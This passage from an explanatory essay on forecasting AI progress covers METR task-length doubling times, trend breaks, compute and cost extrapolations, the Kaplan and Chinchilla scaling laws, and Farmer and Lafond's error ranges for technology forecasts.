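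|---|---|---|---|
| Last year (4 points) | 0 | 1.04 | factor of 2.1 |
| Last 2 years (7 points) | 0 | 0.60 | factor of 1.5 |
| Last 3 years (10 points) | 0.64 | 0.44 | factor of 1.7 |
| Last 4 years (13 points) | 1.24 | 0.36 | factor of 2.4 |
| All 7 years (22 points) | 2.24 | 0.25 | factor of 4.8 |

The window that starts at the break does well, but one that starts four months earlier does slightly better, because the extra data point reduces noise more than it increases bias. Starting a year too early hurts the forecast less than starting a year too late.

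Choosing the window after looking at the data introduces another error. Someone who tries several starting dates and keeps the one that gives the fastest growth will tend to overestimate the rate, for the same reason that the top scorer among several equally capable AIs tends to have been lucky.

### Restarting from the latest value

In a series of works from the 1990s onwards, the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry separated errors in economic forecasts by source, including badly estimated parameters, misspecified models, random shocks and changes in the economy itself. They concluded that most systematic failures come from shifts in the average level or growth rate of a series. Other errors, even large ones, tend to do less lasting damage. This helps explain why crude methods can beat careful models of the economy. A forecast that starts from the latest value adapts to a shift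 immediately, while a model's forecasts keep returning to the old average.

Their remedy is to restart the forecast from the latest value, for example by adding the model's most recent error to its forecasts. In the example above, the forecaster would keep the slope of the line fitted to all seven years but draw it from the last measurement. This cuts the typical error a year ahead from a factor of 4.8 to 2.2, and no one needs to find the break. If there was no break, restarting raises the typical error from a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, because all the noise in the last measurement carries over into the forecast.

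The growth rate is harder to update quickly. If the forecaster also replaced the slope with the growth between the last two measurements, the typical error would be 2.5 doublings, or a factor of 5.7. For AI series, a sensible compromise is to start from recent measurements but estimate the growth rate over a couple of years. If the latest point is a record, it is likely to be too high, so averaging the last few gaps gives a safer correction than using the last gap alone.

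### METR's doubling times

METR's estimates of the doubling time of AI task length have fallen as the data have grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), published in March, estimated a doubling time of seven months from six years of AIs and noted a possible acceleration. A later revision added OpenAI's o3 and found it significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). This is persuasive for a single point, but o3 also set a record, and record results tend to be partly due to luck.

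| Published | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Kwa and colleagues | AIs from 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| 2025, Kwa and colleagues | AIs from 2024 | 143 days |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | AIs from 2024 | 185 days |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | AIs from 2025 so far | 135 days |
| January 2026, METR | AIs since 2023 | 165 days (131 on revised tasks) |
| January 2026, METR | AIs since 2024 | 109 days (89 on revised tasks) |

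The two figures for 2024 differ by 42 days, perhaps partly because the analysts date the AIs differently. Kwa and colleagues use the day a developer first announced a model, whereas Greenblatt uses the day of its public release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, but Greenblatt counts it in 2025. With so few AIs in a year, moving one of them can change the year's growth rate a lot.

The interval around the long-run estimate gave little indication of the faster growth that followed. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If task length keeps doubling from about 40 hours at the November 2026 pace of once every 3.6 months, AI will reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, a year before that range begins.

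Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves also tested for a break in the trend. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best forecasts of METR's task lengths, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics tests. The reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted each measure nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain.

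The fourth measure, an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no break. WeirdML gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so it may not test the skills that recent training has improved most. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change.

### A break that seemed not to have come

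In early 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which might have brought task lengths of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks METR was then using. In the August review, Greenblatt judged progress to be about 50% faster than the historical rate, but suspected a one-time gain around o3 followed by progress closer to the historical rate.

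Greenblatt therefore forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, and two-week tasks around the start of 2028. Greenblatt also lowered the estimated chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but the chance for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

Starting from GPT-5's task length, a doubling time of 170 days would have given about 15 hours by November 2026, or 23 hours using METR's revised measurement of GPT-5. The best AI reached about 40 hours. Greenblatt had first expected too much acceleration and then, eight months later, too little. The August revision was reasonable given the data available, because a difference of half a doubling in a single measurement was enough to produce most of the apparent speed-up.

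### A forecast overtaken within weeks

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a task length of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a task length of 5.3 hours. Growth from 5.3 to 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 6.1 months, slightly shorter than the long-run seven months. The 20th and 80th percentiles imply doubling times of about 8.8 and 4.5 months, so the range included the long-run rate.

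Opus 4.6 arrived 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. At the median pace, its task length should have been about 7 hours, rather than the 12 METR estimated. But METR's interval (5.3 to 66 hours) includes 7, so the measurement alone did not refute the forecast. Cotra gave more weight to the individual results. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra concluded that after ten more months of progress, AIs were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks.

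That conclusion held up, but the January distribution did better than the March guess of over 100 hours. In March Cotra also no longer saw a solid trend for ruling out the automation of AI research that year. But the task-length trend remained usable. From late November 2025 to November 2026, task length doubled about 2.9 times, or once every 4.1 months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR looked for a break in the trend at a single company, Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company had given METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff.

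*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR team judged progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026 to be about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, a range that reflects judgement and is not a statistical interval. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), whose scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

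The figure of 1.9 depends on several choices:

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with unreleased models | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, before METR added the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or difficulty scale. METR found that most of the alternative scales fitted the data about equally well. The last row comes from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), which suggests that Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its competitors.

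The estimated speed-up depends on the baseline as much as on the recent data. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster. If that made the baseline 20% too low, the true speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9. Descriptions of the baseline also vary. Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months, while Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

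Unreleased models helped distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in the growth rate. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, about two months after Opus 4.6, with the same growth rate before and after. But the newer unreleased models moved further and further from the old trend line, which a single jump would not produce. METR dated these models by when most of Anthropic's staff could use them.

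Anthropic told METR that it had redacted most of the key evidence because the details could help other developers speed up. METR kept control of its conclusions but never tried the unreleased models itself. The redactions make it harder to rule out a mistake, but they do not make one likely, because METR could see the data and disclosed the limits on what it could report.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR used the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

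### What caused the speed-up

Three common explanations are reasoning training, AI-assisted research, and changes in measurement. They imply different forecasts, but the evidence suggests that each explains part of the pattern in the charts.

Changes in measurement explain the least of the acceleration. METR's new task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, much less than the fall from seven months to under four. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch below 30 minutes, but it cannot explain growth after early 2025 because the best AIs had already passed 30 minutes by then. Epoch AI also found acceleration on its mathematics index, which uses none of METR's tasks.

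Reasoning training could explain the first break, in 2024, because the timing fits. Epoch AI warns that the term covers several changes that happened within a few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer, so the data cannot show which change mattered most.

AI-assisted research probably came too late to cause that break. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

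In spring 2026, the explanation that AI was speeding up AI research still looked weak for the latest models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used an estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Todd thought Mythos was more likely above trend because of a fluke, catching up, or an unusually large training run, and proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were also above trend.

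METR's later assessment counted against two of those explanations. The internal models that followed stayed above the old trend, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up applies to October 2026, and METR thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. The figure is subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

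METR's task-length chart, which covers the whole industry, does not clearly show this second break. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 to 109 days in the January 2026 estimates, and the November figure was 3.6 months (about 110 days). These estimates use different task sets, which could hide a modest acceleration. For now, a forecaster has good evidence of an industry-wide break in 2024 and weaker evidence of another at one company in late 2025.

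### Breaks that would slow the trend

Greenblatt raised the possibility in 2025 that reinforcement learning may give diminishing returns as developers apply more of it to the same underlying model. Growth in computing power could also slow, because it depends on spending. Either would lower the growth rate, which could also return to its long-run average without any identifiable cause.

Governments or companies could also slow AI development deliberately. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. A short pause lowers the trend line but doesn't change its growth rate. If all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed with a doubling time of 3.6 months, later task lengths would be about 25% below the old trend line.

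The chart could also show a slowdown if companies kept their strongest models for internal use. Public measurements would then fall behind even if research continued at the same pace. The data on Anthropic's unreleased models show how much public measurements can miss.

Chow's test detects a slowdown no faster than a speed-up. If the doubling time went from four months back to seven, the test would again have about an even chance of detecting the change after a year, and a lower chance if measurements stayed as noisy as METR's for Opus 4.6. By then, a forecast that still assumed a four-month doubling time would be 2.4 times too high.

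## Extrapolating computing power and cost

A break in the trend of task length takes about a year to show up in the measurements. Some forecasters therefore start from the resources that go into AI. They extrapolate spending, the computing power each dollar buys and the efficiency of training methods, and use the result to estimate AI's abilities. This lets them account for companies' plans, which a curve fitted to test scores leaves out. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must already be building the ones they will use in late 2028.

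The calculation multiplies three quantities:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these give 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of fivefold. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute current training methods need for a given result than the methods of a base year. Work based on the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates that it grows about sixfold a year. Multiplying this by fivefold growth in training compute gives 30-fold annual growth in effective compute. If efficiency actually grew threefold a year, a three-year forecast of effective compute would be eight times too high.

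The relationship between training compute and ability is harder to estimate. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. When the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, a tenfold increase in compute accompanied tasks about 5 times as long. At the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, the same increase accompanies tasks about 27 times as long. A forecaster who predicted training compute perfectly but assumed the old relationship still held would have missed the entire speed-up in task length.

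### OpenAI's 2018 trend

The best-known extrapolation of computing power comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It plotted the computing power used to train 15 well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. For most systems, OpenAI counted the operations directly. For the rest, it multiplied training time by the number of chips and assumed that the chips were busy a third of the time. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

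The largest run trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* gives the run's size as about 1,800 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the run took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations.

Doubling every 3.4 months for eight years gives about 28 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 320 million. The trend implied a training run of about 5 × 10^31 operations by late 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 100,000. The largest known AI data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, would need about a thousand years at full speed to complete the extrapolated run.

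The slope was not the only problem. The next table starts from AlphaGo Zero and applies other doubling times to the same eight years.

| Doubling time | Forecast for late 2025 | Forecast ÷ Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 5 × 10^31 | 100,000 |
| 5.2 months (Epoch AI, since 2020) | 6 × 10^28 | 115 |
| 8 months | 7 × 10^26 | 1.3 |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 3 × 10^24 | 0.005 |

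A forecast that starts from AlphaGo Zero is more than 100 times too high even with the growth rate that Epoch AI later measured, because AlphaGo Zero used far more computing power than other systems. A program that plays against itself can generate as much training data as its developer will pay for, while the language models of the time learned from a fixed collection of text. OpenAI's chart put both kinds of system on one trend line, and AlphaGo Zero was its last and highest point.

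The compute used in the largest training runs then grew little for more than two years. A 2020 model used about 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 system at the start of the series, but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, an early check on the forecast, calculated that keeping up with the trend would take about 100 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. Such a run would have cost $200 million to $1.5 billion, compared with $5 million to $12 million for GPT-3.

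OpenAI thought this growth could last "several more years" but did not forecast eight. It warned that past trends cannot show how long a trend will continue.

### How soon the money runs out

OpenAI expected growth to continue partly because the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". But spending that grows exponentially can reach a distant limit quickly. Suppose the largest run used $5 million of hardware, which is 1/200,000 of $1 trillion. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year (the rate that a 3.4-month doubling time implies) and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year, spending must grow 7.7-fold a year. It would reach the whole world's hardware budget in six years. If the budget were ten times as large, growth could continue for only about one more year.

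*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), published within two months of OpenAI's post, argued that such growth could not last many years. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated when the trend would reach the limit of chip supply. It found that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would need every GPU (the type of chip that most AI training uses) in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser also pointed to the cost of training and the difficulty of making very many chips work on one model, and suspected that the slowdown had already begun.

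A budget limit gives the latest date at which a trend can end, and this trend ended well before that date. It also can't be used to predict the growth rate afterwards. Someone who expected a return to Moore's law would have underestimated the largest training run of 2025 by a factor of about 200.

Epoch AI now estimates growth from the five most compute-intensive language models at each point since 2020, so a single unusual project affects the estimate less. Its 90% interval for the yearly growth factor is 4 to 6, which implies growth of 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold over five years, even if the trend doesn't change.

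This trend would run into resource limits later than the 2018 trend. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest run used 1% of that capacity today and kept growing fivefold a year, it would need all of the capacity in 11 years at these rates. But the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in total capacity slows to the same rate, the largest run would need all of it in less than seven years.

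Companies will hesitate long before that, because they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000, so one run would have occupied roughly half of its chips for three months.

### When the compute figures are guesses

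Most developers no longer publish their training compute, so trend lines rely partly on outside estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. One participant pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

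The database entries for earlier Claude models show how an overestimate can arise. Epoch AI inferred the compute of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's comment that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", which is consistent with anything from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations. It marked its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

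Estimating a model's training compute from its ability scores assumes that its developer's training methods are about as efficient as other developers'. If a company has better methods, its models score higher for the same compute, and the estimate is too high. Using these estimates to forecast ability from compute is also circular, because they are based on ability scores.

As with task lengths, a constant error only shifts the trend line, but an error that grows over time changes its slope. Suppose the early figures are correct because developers published them, and only the 2026 figure is three times too high. If measured growth over the six years to 2026 were fivefold a year, true growth would be 4.2-fold. A forecast for 2030 would be six times too high, because it would start from the inflated 2026 figure and also assume growth that is too fast.

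The problem may be specific to Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). That belief is hard to check because the competitors don't publish their figures either.

For a given growth rate of effective compute, overestimating growth in training compute means underestimating growth in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute that grows 30-fold a year could come from fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, or from fourfold and 7.5-fold growth. Both give the same forecast as long as the two trends continue. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow 36-fold over two years in the first case and 56-fold in the second, so someone who had overestimated compute growth would expect too large a slowdown.

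Regulation also depends on these figures, because some laws apply only to models above a compute threshold, often 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027. If its compute estimates were all three times too high, the count would reach any given number about eight months later than projected. IT之家 reports that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

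### Two scaling laws and two pieces of advice

To estimate a model's ability from its compute, forecasters often use a *scaling law*, a formula for how the model's error falls as its developer adds resources. This error, called the *loss*, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The two most influential scaling laws for language models led to conflicting recommendations.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. This relationship is a *power law*, which is a straight line on a graph with log scales on both axes. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the amount of training text, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must learn from less text. They estimated that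 the best number of parameters is proportional to compute to the power of 0.73.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the exponent at about 0.5, which means parameters and text should grow equally fast. The table shows how much the two rules diverge as the budget grows.

| Budget multiplied by | Parameters, 2020 rule | Text, 2020 rule | Parameters and text, 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
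| 10 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 155 | 6.5 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 24,000 | 42 | 1,000 |

The 2020 rule recommends a model 1.7 times as large as the 2022 rule does for a tenfold increase in computing power, and 24 times as large for a millionfold increase. Hoffmann's team tested the 2022 rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

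Researchers later traced most of the gap to details of the 2020 experiments. Pearce and Song (2024) found that much of it arose because Kaplan's team used small models and didn't count their *embedding* parameters, which store a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. These parameters make up a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a large one. Suppose a small model has 5 million embedding parameters and 5 million others, and a larger one has 20 million and 80 million. The total grows 10-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 16-fold. If the best total size grows as the square root of compute, the larger model needs 100 times the compute. Leaving out the embeddings would then give an exponent of 0.60 instead of 0.50.

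Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and identified three causes of its disagreement with the 2022 rule: how the researchers counted the computation in the model's last layer, how long they warmed up training, and their use of settings that did not suit every model size. After these were corrected, the two agreed. Hoffmann's team had suspected the schedule for reducing the size of training steps, but changing it turned out not to be essential.

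Each of these causes changes the slope slightly over the range of the experiments, but not enough to produce a visible bend in the data. The error grows when developers apply the rule to budgets thousands of times larger.

A power law also has no floor. Some text is unpredictable, so Hoffmann's team added a constant that the loss can never fall below, about 1.69 on their data. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. With ten times the compute, their formula gives about 1.91, and a pure power law with the same starting slope gives 1.89. With 10,000 times the compute, the formula gives 1.77 and the power law gives 1.61, which is below the floor. (Besiroglu and colleagues could not reproduce the formula's exact constants in 2024, so these figures are only illustrative.)

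Even a correct scaling law forecasts a model's loss rather than its ability to do a job. As Kaplan noted in 2026, loss measures only the first stage of training. It helps forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, from which models now gain much of their skill at coding and science.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of AI seems to follow one of the clearest trends. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of hard science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

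How fast costs fall depends on the task and the score. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Over two years, a 9-fold annual fall divides the price by 81, and a 900-fold annual fall divides it by 810,000.

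The fall in cost also slows with time, from 66% a quarter when an AI first reaches a score to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If the quarterly rate slows steadily, the cost falls about 350-fold over those two years. A forecaster who extended the first quarter's rate would predict a 5,600-fold fall, 16 times too large.

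Choosing a different price series can reverse the direction of the trend. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared several ways of measuring list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. One followed each model's own price over time. Another used a *hedonic index*, which estimates how price varies with ability and then tracks the price of a constant level of ability. The next table applies each measure's yearly rate of price change to a starting bill of $100.

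| Series | Change per year | After three years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5 times higher | $4,300 | Epoch AI |
| Average price per token of the models on sale | 7% higher | $123 | Zhu |
| Price per token of the same model | 7% lower | $81 | Zhu |
| Price per token at constant ability | 40% lower | $22 | Zhu |
| Cost of a fixed test score | 13 times lower | $0.05 | Roodman and Bye |

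The series cover different periods, but they disagree mostly because they hold different things constant. The price of an existing model barely changes. A given level of ability gets cheaper mainly because new models do more for a similar price, so an index that follows existing models misses most of the decline.

Holding ability constant requires a way to measure it, and the result depends on the measure. Zhu flagged six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but it roughly halved the estimated yearly fall in the index under two of three statistical treatments. The index also did not fall between January and July 2026, so extending its average rate of decline would have wrongly predicted a fall.

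The cost of using the newest AI on the hardest tasks it can do may rise even as the cost of a fixed task falls. Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent progress was possible only with more costly models. Suppose the newest AI's price per token stays the same, and the tokens it needs grow in proportion to the length of the task. If the length of the longest tasks it can do doubles every 3.6 months, running the best AI at the limit of its ability costs ten times as much each year. Over the same year, the cost of a task of fixed length could fall 13-fold. A company that used the falling price to budget for next year's hardest tasks would set aside too little money.

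The rising cost need not make AI less competitive with people, because a task that takes a person ten times as long also costs ten times as much in wages. Competitiveness depends on the cost of each completed task, including failed attempts and checking. Zhu's data are thin and do not establish that this cost has fallen at constant ability. The token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month.

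## Setting the error range from past technology forecasts

Forecasters also have a longer record of comparing extrapolations with outcomes for costs than for anything else. Researchers have checked thousands of past forecasts for products such as solar panels, transistors and beer. The size of the errors in those forecasts can be used to set the error range around an AI trend, without relying on how closely a line fits the data.

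### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The usual error formula for a straight line assumes a *fixed trend*: each value lands near a line that never moves, and a miss in one year has no effect on the next. A *random walk with drift* starts from the previous value instead:

log y this year = log y last year + μ + shock

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. Suppose a shortage of materials makes solar panels 20% dearer than the trend line implies. Under a fixed trend, the best forecast for next year is back on the old line. Under a random walk, every later forecast is 20% higher, because the shock stays in the series and later shocks add to it.

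If the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast t years ahead is

K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term is the accumulated shocks, which grow even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The second is the error in the estimated drift. The fixed-trend formula has no term for accumulated shocks.

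The table shows the errors, in units of K, from fitting a fixed trend to 11 yearly values generated by a random walk.

| Years ahead | Error according to the fixed-trend formula | Actual error of the fitted line | Error when starting from the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Ten years ahead, the fitted line's actual error is about three times what the formula gives, and a nominal 95% range contains the outcome only about half the time. The formula is based on the assumption that future values will stay as close to the line as past values. But the line is fitted through the middle of a wandering series, so the past values look closer to it than the size of the shocks would suggest.

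Conversely, if the trend is fixed but the forecaster uses the random-walk formula, the ten-year range in this example is about 2.7 times too wide.

### Replaying 6,391 forecasts

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on the yearly costs of 53 technologies, mostly chemicals but also electronics, energy, household appliances and DNA sequencing. For each technology, they took six consecutive yearly costs, which give five changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the window forward a year at a time, and produced 6,391 forecasts.

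To pool a steady product such as milk with a volatile one such as memory chips, they divided each error by the product's estimated volatility K. If the random walk is right, the average squared result should be

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

The new factor at the front allows for error in K, which the forecaster must also estimate from only m changes. When m is 5, the factor is 2, so the formula gives 2.4 at one year ahead, 20 at five years and 200 at twenty.

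The actual errors grew with distance as the formula describes, but they were about twice as large, and a statistical test clearly rejected the simple version. Farmer and Lafond then let shocks carry over, so each year's change includes 0.63 of the previous year's shock. With that change, the predicted errors matched the real ones at almost every distance. The weakness is that they chose 0.63 to match the errors. Estimating it from the individual cost series gives about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors, and they leave open whether the model is correctly specified.

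The solar forecast in "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) shows how wide a realistic error range can be. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Continuing that trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. Even with 33 years of price data, the forecast gave a probability of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

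Some of the 53 series contain clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks, so the measured errors include their effects. Even so, the trends had predictive value. Errors also shrank as the window grew from 4 changes to 16, as expected if growth rates are roughly constant. For AI task length, however, a longer window increased errors, because data from before 2023 made forecasts too low.

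### The technologies they left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant. These include crude oil, sugar, maize and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year.

Keeping only technologies whose costs fell significantly over the whole series is reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster partway through a series could not have known which ones would qualify. A product that improved for eight years and then became more expensive again might fail the test, and the forecasts that missed the reversal would be left out. The remaining errors are therefore probably a little too small, and too few of them come from trends that did not continue. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half of the technologies at random made little difference, but random removal cannot reveal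 this bias.

Selection also happened earlier, when the data were collected. Most of these series come from a database that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues built from whatever cost records they could find (*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, 2013), and people tend to keep long records of products that succeeded.

AI is already known to improve, so the 13 dropped products matter less than they would for a new kind of battery. Dropping them still affects the probability a forecaster should give to a strong trend stalling.

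### The error range for AI

A forecaster applying the formula to AI needs a value for K, and one source is AI's own record. The doubling times in METR's data imply growth of about 2.0 doublings in 2024, 2.7 in 2025 and 2.9 in the year to November 2026. The standard deviation of these growth figures is about half a doubling, or 0.34 in natural logs. But three values are too few to estimate volatility well. The true K could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2, according to the standard formula for the uncertainty in a standard deviation.

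Other technologies offer a second source. Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement goes with larger shocks, and fitted a straight line:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement in the log of cost

A doubling time of seven months is an improvement of 1.19 a year in natural log units, which gives a K of 0.92. With m = 5, one standard deviation two years ahead is 0.92 × √(2 + 4/5) = 1.54, or a factor of 4.7 in either direction. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) drops out because K is no longer estimated from the five changes. If 0.63 of each year's shock carries over into the next year, the error factor rises from 4.7 to 6.2.

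If task length is one hour today, the central forecast would then be 11 hours, with about a two-thirds chance that the actual length falls between 2.3 and 50 hours. METR's interval for the slope of the long-run trend gave 10 to 23 hours for the same forecast, which was meant as a 95% range.

AI improves faster than anything in the data, so this K is an extrapolation. DNA sequencing was the fastest of the 53 technologies, at 0.84 a year. Only four others, all computer hardware or lasers, improved by more than 0.12 a year. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a power law to the same points, K = 0.51 × improvement^0.72. The table compares the one-standard-deviation error factors from the two fits for forecasts two years ahead.

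| Series | Improvement per year | Straight-line fit | Power-law fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| AI task length, 7-month doubling | 1.19 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| AI task length, 3.6-month doubling | 2.31 | 20 | 4.7 |

The two curves agree for an ordinary product but differ by a factor of four at AI's current pace, so the error range, like the forecast, depends on the choice of curve.

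One AI forecast can now be checked against these ranges. In March 2025 the best AI that METR had measured had a task length of about an hour. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the best task length should have reached about 7 hours by November 2026. It was actually about 40 hours, 5.5 times as long. Even the fastest rate in METR's interval gives only 14 hours. The error is about 1.2 standard deviations with the straight-line K and 2.0 with the power-law K, so the outcome looks somewhat unusual under the random walk, but nearly impossible under the fixed trend.

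### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond extrapolate a general form of *Moore's law*, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Under *Wright's law*, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of *cumulative production*, the number of units ever made.

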